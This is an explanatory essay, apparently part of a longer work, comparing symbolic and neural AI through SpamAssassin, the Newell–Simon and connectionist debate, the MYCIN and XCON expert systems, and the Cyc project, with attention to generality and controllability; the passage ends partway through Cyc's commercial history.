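# Symbolic and neural AI: what each has achieved and how far each is from general intelligence that people can control

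## Symbolic AI, neural AI and the goal of a general system that people can direct

Artificial intelligence has two main traditions. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols, rules or programs and reasons or searches over them. Neural AI, whose older name is connectionism, trains networks on data or feedback by adjusting their numerical weights. Many working systems combine the two, and researchers call these hybrid or neurosymbolic systems. Symbolic programs dominated the field when it took shape in the mid-1950s, but the strongest systems of 2026 are based on neural networks.

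Symbolic and neural AI have both produced useful things. Building a system that has general intelligence and that people can direct and adapt to their own purposes is harder. General intelligence here means the ability to learn and carry out a wide range of tasks, including ones the system's designers did not foresee. Measured against both goals, much of AI is a partial success that works in practice but falls short on generality, control, or both.

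### One task done both ways

The free junk mail filter SpamAssassin, for example, works from written rules. Each rule has a pattern to look for and a score. The filter adds up the scores of the rules that match a message and treats the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, normally 5.

Kettler's *Writing and Testing New Rules* starts with a toy rule that searches the body of a message for "test" and adds 0.1 to the score if it finds it. The rule also matches "testing" and "attest", so the rule's author adds a short code on either side of the word to make it match only the whole word. Anyone who can read the notation can see what the rule looks for, how much it adds to the score and where to change it.

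Crude rules can work surprisingly well. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham reports that the single word "click" picked out 79.7% of the spam in one collection, with only 1.2% false positives. But he spent about six months working on software that looked for individual features of spam before a statistical filter did better, missing fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagging no legitimate mail. That filter was not a neural network, but it too relied on examples instead of written rules. Rules make mistakes partly because the meaning of a phrase depends on its context. Kettler warns that phrases which look like sure signs of pornographic spam also appear in health newsletters and notes from the doctor.

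A neural spam filter learns from mail that people have already sorted. The network turns each message into numbers and combines them using its weights to estimate how likely the message is to be spam. When the estimate is off, the training procedure adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the network learns to treat offers of cheap pills as suspicious, that knowledge is stored in its weights, not in a rule that someone wrote.

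A very small network shows the arithmetic, and it happens to be part of SpamAssassin. Somebody or something has to decide how many points each rule is worth. Stern (2004), in *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool*, gave the job to a perceptron, a network with a single artificial neuron. Let x₁ be 1 if the first rule fires on a message and 0 if it does not, and so on for the other rules. The neuron computes

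f = bias + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …  and then  y = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)),

so that y always lies between 0 and 1. The target t is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. The program works out an error term, E = y(1 − y)(t − y), and adds E × (learning rate) ÷ (number of rules that fired + 1) to the weight of every rule that fired.

Suppose a spam message trips two rules with weights 0.5 and 0.3, and the bias is −2. Then f is −1.2 and y is about 0.23, which wrongly suggests that the message is not spam. E is about 0.137, and at Stern's default learning rate of 2, both weights rise by about 0.09. The program makes fifteen shuffled passes through the whole collection, which took about 15 seconds on a computer of the time, compared with several hours for the earlier method. The formula score = −threshold × weight ÷ bias then converts the weights back into points. With a negative bias, a message's total points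 exceed the threshold exactly when f is above zero.

SpamAssassin is therefore a hybrid. People write the patterns, and a trained neuron sets how many points each one is worth. Even this much learning makes the scores harder to understand. According to SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?*, a rule that fires when a statistical classifier is about 80% sure of spam can end up with more points than the rule for 99%, which looks like a mistake. This happens because messages in the 99% group tend to trigger many other rules too, so training can lower the points for the 99% rule.

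A spam filter that has only text rules will deliver an advertisement whose words sit inside a picture if nobody planned for such messages, because it finds nothing to match. The filter fails completely, but the cause is easy to diagnose, and someone can write a new rule the same day. A trained network will always produce some estimate, based on what the new message has in common with old ones. It may be right because of patterns nobody thought of, but when it is wrong, people may be unable to find out why. Kumaran (2019), in *Spam does not bring us joy*, credits new learned filters at Google with blocking about 100 million extra spam messages a day in Gmail, including image-based messages and mail from newly created domains. These filters ran alongside written rules. The figure comes from a product announcement and is not accompanied by a count of wrongly blocked mail.

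The two kinds of filter also differ in how a user changes them. Kettler's guide includes the case of a bankruptcy lawyer, who needs to receive mail that most people don't want. In SpamAssassin, the lawyer gives the filter an instruction by editing a few scores in a personal settings file. With a purely learned filter, the lawyer supplies evidence by marking messages as wanted, then waits for the right weights to change, ideally without changing others. This can work, and Kumaran lists personal tailoring among the advantages of learning.

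### What each side claimed

The founders of both traditions wanted to build general intelligence, rather than machines for single tasks such as sorting mail. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon University set out the symbolic position in a 1975 lecture, published the next year as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They define a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, combines them into larger structures called expressions, and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression "designates" an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. The system can "interpret" an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. General-purpose computers closely fit this description, as Newell and Simon intended.

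Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that people could organise any physical symbol system of adequate size to show general intelligence. "Necessary", the bolder claim, means that anything that shows general intelligence, including a human being, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "General intelligent action" means action of the same scope as human action, within some limits of speed and complexity.

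Newell and Simon offered the physical symbol system hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false. As evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for general intelligence, they pointed to programs, such as chess programs that had progressed from only making legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. They cited symbolic models of how people solve problems as evidence that such systems are also necessary. They added that no rival theory was nearly as detailed as theirs.

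That last argument held for about ten years, until Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, revived the idea that intelligence emerges when large numbers of simple processing units interact. They complained that symbol-processing machines had provided no good way to retrieve knowledge by its content and combine it with other knowledge, and had nothing to do with the strengths and weaknesses of the brain's hardware. Neurons are slow and noisy, so they argued that the brain must do a huge amount of work in parallel to get anything done in real time.

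*The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the book's opening chapter by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, places knowledge in the strengths of the connections between units, so learning means finding the right strengths. Earlier theories of learning had aimed at explicit rules, whereas this one aims at a network that acts "as though it knew the rules". One example is a model of reading that receives the non-word YEAD with the second letter partly hidden, so that the letter could be E or F. Units for similar words (YEAR, BEAD, DEAD, HEAD and READ) become partly active and together reinforce the E. No word supports the F, so it fades. The model can therefore process a string outside its vocabulary sensibly, even though it contains no spelling rules.

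These claims are closer than the slogans suggest. McClelland and colleagues accepted that thought has a step-by-step character on the scale of seconds, and compared their own work to subatomic physics, which describes the insides of atoms without denying that atoms exist. On their view, rules are approximate descriptions of what the units do. Newell and Simon said that their hypothesis made a specific claim about the architecture of intelligent systems, so a neural network's success does not support it merely because the network runs on an ordinary computer, which is a symbol system. The two sides disagree about whether symbols are necessary for general intelligence. If analysis of a generally intelligent system found no symbols producing its intelligent behavior, Newell and Simon's hypothesis would be refuted.

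In practice the two traditions form a spectrum. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, a history by a self-declared partisan, traces the split to several disputes that happened to divide researchers along the same lines by about 1965: symbols or continuous quantities, problem-solving or recognition, psychology or the study of the nervous system, performance or learning. Some researchers mixed these positions. Goel, in *Looking back, looking ahead*, thinks that even the names are misleading. In Goel's view, the symbolic school is really committed to using knowledge in reasoning and learning, and the connectionists to learning from data with little prior knowledge. Goel adds that connectionists use more knowledge than they tend to admit. For example, the designers of image-recognition networks choose a structure that lets the network recognise an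 object wherever it sits in the picture. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, combined neural networks with a symbolic tree search. For systems like these, asking which part does which job is more useful than asking which camp they belong to.

### Generality, control and customisation

Newell and Simon's definition of general intelligent action requires behaviour to suit "the ends of the system", but it does not require those ends to match what the system's users want. A machine could therefore meet the definition in full without being useful to anyone else.

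Control and customisation are separate demands from generality. A system is controllable if people can reliably bring it to the behaviour they want and keep it from behaviour they have ruled out, whatever situation it starts from. Researchers have formal measures of controllability for language models. A system is customisable if its users can give it new goals, rules or habits without rebuilding it or causing unwanted changes elsewhere.

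Generality, ease of customisation and controllability are separate properties, though people often confuse them, perhaps because a good colleague has all three. A pocket calculator is about as controllable as a machine can be, but it does only arithmetic and nobody can teach it anything else. A gifted but wilful employee can take on almost any job, including kinds of work that did not exist when they were hired, but will do each one their own way. A programmable thermostat accepts any timetable its owner enters, but it can only manage heating. An eager assistant may learn every preference an employer mentions, from fonts to meeting days, yet occasionally send a confidential file to the wrong client. That assistant is general and easy to customise, but the employer does not have control.

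Early AI programs could do hard tasks without being general. Newell recalls that the first major programs each showed that a machine could do one hard, well-defined task, such as chess or theorem-proving. The same programs could not do the trivial things that people call common sense. From the mid-1960s, researchers turned to small artificial puzzles, such as how a monkey could reach some bananas, because they now aimed for generality rather than power.

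Control and customisation can conflict. When SpamAssassin runs as a shared background service, it ignores by default any new rules that individual users write. Kettler explains that this is because a malicious user could in theory write a pattern that exploits the service and takes over the whole machine. An administrator can lift the restriction, at some risk.

### How to build AI, or what minds are

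The founders of symbolic and neural AI made claims about human thought as well as machines, and those claims are still debated. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that modern networks have weakened the case for a symbolic mind. That case rested largely on people's ability to combine familiar ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly, and networks now do something similar. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that did not appear in its training data. On this view, symbols describe the problems a mind has to solve, and networks come closer to describing how it solves them. The match is imperfect, because language models learn from trillions of words and a person needs something like 10 million to 100 million.

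Newer evidence partly supports the symbolic side. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for hidden symbols inside networks. If a network represented a sentence only by adding up a list of numbers for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. They hypothesized that networks instead tie each word to its position. In mathematical terms, each word has a vector f and each position a vector r. Multiplying every number in f by every number in r gives a grid of numbers. The network's representation is approximately the sum of these grids, turned into a single vector by a matrix W and shifted by a vector b: W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

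To test this, they fitted the equation to a network's internal vectors, then replaced those vectors with the equation's output and ran the rest of the network. Behaviour stayed largely the same, both in small networks that manipulate lists and in seven large language models. They could also edit the structure. When they moved "clever" from the subject's slot to the object's in the internal representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

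This is striking and gives some support to Newell and Simon's claim of necessity, but it does not yet establish the full claim. The domains tested in most depth were arithmetic, logic, computer code and language, where one would most expect to find symbols. Words tied to positions also fall well short of a physical symbol system, which must hold expressions for every process it can perform and be able to carry them out.

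For anyone who wants a general system that people can direct, the engineering question has to come before the question about minds. Settling the question about minds would not bring the bankruptcy lawyer any closer to receiving the clients' mail. Even if human thought turned out to be entirely symbolic, the best way to build AI might still be something else. Newell reports an old engineers' saying that nobody builds a flying machine by simulating the flight of birds. And if networks do contain hidden symbols, users still have no text to edit, at least until someone turns experiments like McCoy and colleagues' into practical tools.

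Past systems also provide evidence on this question, although people disagree about whether a partial success is a step towards the goal. The same three questions are worth asking about an expert system from the 1970s and a language model from 2026: what it delivered to its users, how general it was when given tasks its designers had not planned for, and how far people could direct it and adapt it to their own purposes.

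## MYCIN and XCON, expert systems built from written rules

An expert system is a program that does part of a specialist's job by applying knowledge collected from specialists. Researchers at Stanford University began work on one of the best known, MYCIN, in 1972. It advised doctors on which drugs to give patients with serious bacterial infections, at first infections of the blood. XCON, which the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used from 1980, checked customers' computer orders and worked out how to fit the parts together.

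Both programs keep their knowledge separate from the code that applies it. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) illustrate the difference this makes with a payroll program. An ordinary payroll program contains a good deal of knowledge about tax, but its programmers have fixed in advance how it uses that knowledge, so it could not give tax advice without being recoded. A knowledge-based system holds its knowledge explicitly and has some flexibility in how it uses that knowledge.

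MYCIN and XCON store their knowledge as production rules. Each rule has an IF part, which lists conditions, and a THEN part, which gives the conclusion or action that follows when all the conditions hold. Getting an expert's knowledge into a program became known as knowledge engineering, a term that *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits to the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum.

### Reasoning backwards from a diagnosis

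In plain English, one of MYCIN's rules is:

IF the organism is gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and it grows without oxygen, THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

"Gram-negative" describes the result of a standard laboratory stain, and *Bacteroides* is a group of bacteria that normally live in the gut.

MYCIN applies its rules by backward chaining, working from a possible conclusion back to the facts that would support it. To identify an organism, the program collects every rule whose THEN part concerns the organism's identity. One of these is the *Bacteroides* rule, which depends on the organism's stain, its shape and whether it grows without oxygen. For each of these, MYCIN either prompts the doctor for the answer or looks for other rules that could establish it, then checks the conditions of those rules in the same way. If the stain is gram-positive, the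 *Bacteroides* rule fails and MYCIN moves on to the next one.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number that expresses how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. The scale runs from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Shortliffe (1976), in *Computer-Based Medical Consultations*, set out the method, which other builders of expert systems widely adopted. If one rule supports a conclusion with strength a, and another supports it with strength b, the combined support is

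a + b(1 − a).

The first rule leaves a gap of 1 − a between the current support and certainty, and the second closes a fraction b of that gap. If a second rule supports *Bacteroides* with strength 0.5, the total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total can never exceed 1. When the facts are in doubt, MYCIN multiplies the rule's certainty factor by the certainty of its least certain condition. If the doctor is only 0.8 sure that the organism is rod-shaped, and certain of the rest, the first rule contributes 0.48 instead of 0.6.

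The formula treats every rule as a separate piece of evidence. If an expert adds a rule that rests on the same laboratory finding in another form, MYCIN counts the finding twice, and support rises from 0.6 to 0.8 with no new information about the patient. Anyone can read a single MYCIN rule, but to predict its effect, they also need to know the other rules that bear on the same conclusion.

### MYCIN against the physicians

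The best evidence about the quality of MYCIN's advice comes from *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). An earlier study of blood infections had gone well, but it was not blinded, and the specialists had disagreed about the right treatments. The Stanford team then extended MYCIN to cover meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, and the 1979 study tested its advice on that disease.

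A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student) each recommended a treatment from the same written summaries. For each case, eight specialists from other institutions then judged these nine recommendations and the treatment the patient had actually received. They saw all ten in random order and a standard format, and did not know that one came from a computer. They counted a recommendation as acceptable if it matched their own or was a reasonable alternative.

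| Source of the treatment | "Acceptable" ratings (of 80) | Cases accepted by at least five judges (of 10) | Cases where it missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
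| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. The statistical test that Yu and colleagues report shows that the ten sources were not all equally good, but not that MYCIN was better than the specialists. These results suggest that the program performed at about their level. The judges often disagreed with one another, so a score of 65% is better than it may sound. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the judges. The other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

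MYCIN also prescribed drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the hospital's doctors never missed a treatable infection, but they prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

Ten cases is a small sample, although Yu and colleagues say less formal tests on several hundred others also went well. Everyone worked from prepared summaries, so the study could not show whether a busy doctor would enter the right facts or follow the advice.

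MYCIN never entered routine use, and the quality of its advice does not seem to have been the main reason. Yu and colleagues wrote that it was still unsettled whether doctors would accept the program, whether it would improve patients' care, what it would cost and what the legal implications were. Another obstacle was that MYCIN ran on a large shared research computer with no link to hospital records, so a doctor had to type in the details of each case by answering a long series of questions.

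### Reasoning forwards from an order

XCON had an easier route into daily use because the people who needed it worked for the company that paid for it. Digital let its customers choose from hundreds of parts, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Some orders lacked essential parts, and others included incompatible ones. Staff checked each order by hand, and several attempts to automate the job with conventional software had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University then wrote a rule-based program called R1, which Digital renamed XCON.

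XCON works by forward chaining, starting from the facts and applying whatever rules fit them. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a repeating cycle. The program keeps a description of the order and the partly assembled system in working memory. On each cycle, it finds all the rules whose conditions match that description, selects one and carries out its action. This changes the description, so different rules may then match. When two rules match and one uses all the facts that the other uses plus some more, XCON selects the more specific one.

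Three of its rules for power supplies, slightly simplified, show the cycle at work:

- Rule A: IF a module is in a cabinet, there is space for its power supply and a supply is available, THEN put the supply in that space.
- Rule B: IF the same is true, but the module is a "unibus adaptor" and no regulator is available for it, THEN add a regulator to the order.
- Rule C: IF the same is true, the module is a unibus adaptor and a regulator is available, THEN put in both the supply and the regulator.

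Suppose an order includes a unibus adaptor and a power supply but no regulator. Rules A and B both match. B fires first because it is more specific than A, and it adds a regulator. Now A and C match, and C fires because it is also more specific than A. The supply and the regulator are both in place, and XCON goes on to the next job.

A typical order took about 1,000 such steps, with an average of three possible paths at each. MYCIN considered many hypotheses and tested them against the data, but XCON usually built one solution without having to undo a step. McDermott attributes this to the rules, which contained enough knowledge to identify an acceptable next step at each point. The main exception was packing circuit boards into boxes, where the program sometimes had to try several arrangements.

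### XCON's accuracy and savings

Before adopting the program, Digital ran it on 50 recent orders and had six experts examine the results. McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* that the program made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of them were at a finer level of detail than human configurers worked at.

Regular use went less smoothly. Digital's staff expected XCON to get at least 90% of orders right before long, but from May to December 1980 they filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports were split fairly evenly among five causes: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong data about parts, input errors and false alarms. Wrong or missing rules therefore affected roughly one order in six. The 50 test orders had covered only a tiny fraction of what customers could ask for.

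XCON improved as people corrected it. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. Notes from the University of Auckland report that Digital put the saving at around $40 million a year, after spending many millions on development. Both savings estimates are second-hand and they differ widely, so they are best treated as rough. But Digital clearly found the program worth keeping, since *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* describes a decade of work on XCON and related systems.

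### Getting knowledge out of experts

Much of the knowledge XCON needed was not written down. Experts could reliably describe the main stages of the job, but they tended to recall the many details about particular combinations of parts only when they saw the program get something wrong. McDermott therefore ran orders through the program, showed the results to experts, discussed the mistakes with them and wrote new rules.

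This made it hard to tell how much knowledge was still missing. In April 1979, when the program had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders, McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750 rules, because special situations had taken twice as many as the basic task. For two subtasks, he wrote ordinary code instead of rules because the experts swore that they had told him everything, but the experts turned out to be wrong.

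Researchers call this difficulty the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. MYCIN's builders faced it too, and drew on specialists' experience, published cases and hundreds of patients' records from three hospitals. The work continued after each program was good enough to use, because medicine and Digital's catalogue both kept changing. Polit says in *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account of AI at Digital, that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system.

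### What happens when someone changes a rule

Written rules gave people a kind of control that few programs of the time offered. A doctor could ask MYCIN how it had reached a conclusion, and it would list the rules it had used. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) report that specialists in infectious disease could easily correct and update MYCIN's knowledge. Symbolic tools still appeal to industry partly because of this openness.

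MYCIN could explain its advice by citing a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children, but the program did not include the reason for the rule, which is that the drug can permanently stain developing teeth. A doctor deciding whether to make an exception for a child with a dangerous infection would have to find the reason elsewhere.

XCON's early history supports the claim that rules are easy to add. The program was built partly to add missing parts to incomplete orders, but in July 1980 a manager at an assembly plant complained about these additions. The plant built what it could from an incomplete order and asked the customer about the rest, so XCON's diagrams were useless for about a fifth of orders. With less than a month of one person's work, the programmers added about 50 rules that made XCON configure these orders a second time without the added parts. About 100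 more rules let it follow special guidelines for customers buying many similar systems. McDermott says both changes left the existing rules almost untouched.

However, the plant's staff could not make such changes to XCON themselves, so specialists did most of the customising for them. New maintainers took about three months to become proficient in the rule language, and Digital later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

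XCON also became harder to change as it grew. Rules interact even when nobody intends them to, as the power supply rules show. Suppose Digital replaces the regulator with a new model, and an engineer updates rule C to look for the new one but forgets to update rule B. Given an order with no regulator, rule B still adds the old model. Rule C no longer matches, because the new model isn't there. Rule A does match and puts in the power supply without a regulator, so the diagram is wrong even though every rule worked as written.

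XCON's design reduces this risk by grouping the rules by subtask, with about eight in each group in 1980, and letting only the current group fire. But all the groups work on the same partly built computer, so changing a rule in one group can affect what later groups do. Suppose an engineer edits a rule so that XCON more often chooses the larger of two frames for holding circuit boards. A larger frame can lengthen the electrical connection that the boards share, and beyond a certain length the connection needs a repeater, which takes up space in the box. If the boards no longer fit, XCON adds another box to the order, and perhaps another cabinet to hold it. The new cabinet changes the floor plan, which determines the cables XCON selects in its final subtask. To predict all this, the engineer would have to understand parts of the program they hadn't edited.

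In 1980, McDermott and three colleagues rewrote the whole program, partly because piecemeal additions had left it full of redundant and roundabout rules. The new version did more with about 500 rules than the old one had done with 750. But the total had grown to 850 by the end of the year, and Polit puts it at 2,500 in about 1984. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) gives a total of 6,200, with about half of the rules changing every year. That meant changing around 60 rules a week, and each change could interfere with other rules. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and Digital was writing a successor in a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

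### Outside the domain

Both programs were brittle, meaning they worked well within a narrow domain and could fail abruptly outside it. The code that applied MYCIN's rules was fairly general, so Stanford researchers removed the medical knowledge and used the rest, called EMYCIN, as a framework for building other expert systems. But each new system needed its own rules, because rules about meningitis did not apply to other problems, such as a broken leg.

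XCON's success also depended on a well-chosen domain. It began with a single model of computer, the VAX-11/780, which had about 420 parts. Digital's older PDP-11 line had more than ten times as many, with looser constraints on how they fitted together. McDermott thinks that if the project had started with the PDP-11, Digital would probably never have adopted the program.

Even within its domain, XCON had no understanding of the job beyond its rules. The first version laid out each computer in a straight line, ignoring the length of the customer's room, so it could not work out the exact length of some cables. Its subtasks had names but no description of their purpose. When no other rule matched, XCON closed the subtask and moved on, whether the work was complete or a rule was missing.

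A new employee would have known without being told that rooms have walls. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, aimed to overcome brittleness by writing down this kind of common sense.

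## Cyc, forty years of writing down common sense

Cyc is probably the most sustained attempt to reach general intelligence by symbolic means. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He ran it through his own company, Cycorp, from 1995 until he died in 2023. The name comes from "encyclopedia".

Lenat's earlier programs, AM and Eurisko, searched for new mathematical concepts and new rules of thumb. Both made promising discoveries and then stalled, and Lenat concluded that a program needs broad knowledge before it can keep learning. In the 1994 Wired interview *CYC-O*, he recalls that in about 1983 a lack of common sense seemed to be blocking progress in almost every branch of AI. For example, a medical expert system might diagnose a rusty car with measles because of its reddish spots.

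John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, also saw this gap. He wrote in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* in 1986 that no one knew how to make a general database of common-sense knowledge that any program could use. He thought the key problem was finding a language to express it in, but Lenat thought that AI already understood representation and reasoning well enough, and that nobody had done the work of writing the knowledge down.

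### The plan

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) proposed to start with about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, each of a different type. The team would encode what each article said, then what its writer had assumed readers already knew. Between 10 and 50 people would then add the other 30,000 or so articles by 1993, mostly by copying the entry for something similar and editing the differences. The entry for tigers could start from the one for lions. At a paragraph per person per day, this would take about 150 person-years.

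The team first tried an article about coke, the fuel. It described coke as hard, grey and porous, and mentioned its use in extracting metal from ore. It left out that half a piece of coke is still coke, that a fuel normally gets used up, and that nobody would bother making coke unless it was worth more than the coal it is made from. Two sentences McCarthy had suggested were harder: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." To connect them, a reader has to assume that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. Explaining why the news would have reached him led the team to consider curiosity, self-importance and eventually a tree of human goals.

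Even simple sentences had several possible meanings to choose from. "Grebes have small wings" could mean that the wings are short compared with a metre stick, with other aquatic birds' wings, or with the rest of the grebe. Lenat and colleagues found six readings and gave each its own representation. The intended reading was that grebes' wings are smaller relative to their bodies than those of other aquatic birds.

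The team expected this work to get easier. In autumn 1985 each new article needed dozens of new common-sense entries, but the team guessed that after a few thousand articles it would need to add only one entry for every ten articles. Lenat later compared the process to priming a pump. People would enter knowledge by hand until Cyc had enough to learn by reading, and once it had read what people had written, it would run experiments to learn more.

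### From a first step to a smile

Cyc's first entries were frames, records with labelled slots such as "color: gray". These proved too limited, and by the late 1980s the team was writing its assertions in a logical language called CycL. Logic can distinguish "every Swede has a king" from "every Swede has a mother", which look alike in English even though all Swedes share a king but not a mother. CycL also allows statements about other statements, so it can express that Wellington believes that Napoleon is dead.

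Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, illustrate how the reasoning works. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Six everyday rules are enough to answer:

1. A person's daughter is one of their children.
2. People love their children.
3. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. If you see an event, you know who did what.
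5. People are happy to learn of a significant accomplishment by someone they love.
6. When something makes you happy, you smile.

In logical notation, the second rule is

∀x ∀y ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)),

or "for any x and y, if x is a person and x is a parent of y, then x loves y".

The program starts by assuming that the parent is not smiling, the opposite of what it has to prove. It then combines statements two at a time and looks for a contradiction. Rules 1 and 2 together imply that people love their daughters, so this parent loves this girl. The scene description includes the fact that she has never walked before, so she has accomplished something significant by rule 3. Rule 4 implies that the parent knows about it, rule 5 that the parent is happy, and rule 6 that the parent is smiling. This contradicts the starting assumption, so the program rejects that assumption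 and answers yes, with the chain of steps serving as the explanation.

The logic is sound, but the rules are only true by default. Some parents don't love their children, and some happy people don't smile. These small doubts add up over a long argument, and Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the others, the argument would hold only about 37% of the time.

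Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against each answer and applies further rules to choose between them. Suppose that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, most residents of the city of Vitoria speak Basque, and Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc chooses the argument that Fred speaks Basque, because the generalization about Vitoria is more specific than the one about Spaniards. XCON chose between its rules in much the same way.

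### Contexts and specialised reasoners

A knowledge base that covers everything will contain contradictions, such as that Jedi exist in *Star Wars* but not in the real world. Cyc deals with this by dividing its assertions into contexts called microtheories, so a statement can be true in one and false in another. The assertions in a microtheory also share assumptions, so rules in the one for 2023 don't all have to begin "in the year 2023". Microtheories can inherit from more general ones, as the one for Canadian professional hockey does from those for hockey and professional sports. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

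When a new assertion seemed to contradict an old one, a software tool alerted the person entering it, who could then work out which context each belonged to. This let the team accept inconsistencies across the knowledge base as a whole, like those among people's beliefs.

Speed was a harder problem. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat at first thought the main difficulty was searching for correct inferences. A general theorem prover is a program that can in principle work on any set of logical statements, but with millions of statements it has far too many combinations to try. Most symbolic systems gain speed by using a simpler language. Lenat wanted to keep everything CycL could express, so his team added specialised reasoning modules, each with its own way of storing the knowledge it needed. Cyc had 20 of these modules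 by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

One module handles relations that form chains. For example, Austin is in Texas, Texas is in the United States, and so on up to the Milky Way. The module works out all such chains in advance, so it can answer "Is Austin in the Milky Way?" by looking it up. Another module solves quadratic equations, and another balances chemical equations. Whichever module can make progress most efficiently takes a step, and the process repeats until Cyc has an answer or runs out of time.

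Cyc used its general theorem prover only as a last resort. Lenat says in a footnote to the 2023 paper that the team had switched it off about a decade earlier because more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. In practice, Cyc's reasoning was only as general as its collection of specialised modules. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, the team would ask human experts how they did it so quickly, and often wrote another module. The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck therefore applied to methods of reasoning as well as facts.

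### Forecasts and results

Liu's 2025 critical history, *Cyc*, puts the project's total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. It also collects Lenat's forecasts, several of which are specific enough to check.

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | The team encodes about 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993 | The team switched to encoding what encyclopedias leave out, and rewrote much of its work around 1990 |
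| 1991 | Cyc reaches 10 million facts in 1994 or 1995, and then learns more easily by reading than from people | It had about 1 million assertions in 1995 and 15 million in 2015, when people were still entering them |
| 1995 | Cyc starts to learn by reading and discovery within ten years | In 2006 a system for turning English into CycL got about half its sentences right |
| 2001 | With help from internet volunteers, Cyc reaches 100 million assertions by 2007 and knows all that humanity knows by 2011 | It had about 30 million assertions in 2022 |

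Counting assertions is a crude way to measure knowledge, since one general rule can replace many specific ones. It would take on the order of 100 million statements to record that a moose is not a mouse, and likewise for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Cyc's staff instead gave it the standard biological classification and one rule, which was to assume that two groups don't overlap unless one contains the other. In his column for Cognitive World, Lenat stresses that most of Cyc's 15 million items at the time were general, such as "If you own something, you own all its parts".

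The cost per assertion did fall. Cyc had cost about $60 million by 2002, when it held roughly 1.5 million assertions, or $40 each. By Liu's totals, the next 28 million or so cost about $5 each. This may be because a larger knowledge base is easier to extend, as Lenat had predicted. But the early spending also paid for the language and the reasoning programs, and some later assertions probably came from business rules that customers had already written down. Lenat and Marcus wrote in 2023 that someone still checked each new rule by hand before it went in.

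### Paying customers

Cyc did find customers. By 2005 about half of Cycorp's revenue came from US government agencies and the rest from companies, and the firm was profitable and debt-free. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, an obituary of Lenat, lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organisations that asked for Cyc's help in preventing terrorism, detecting insider trading and streamlining databases.

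One government project, the Terrorism Knowledge Base, ran from 2004 to 2008. It covered more than 2,000 terrorists, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. An intelligence specialist with a little training could enter up to 100 assertions an hour using forms and ask questions in constrained English.

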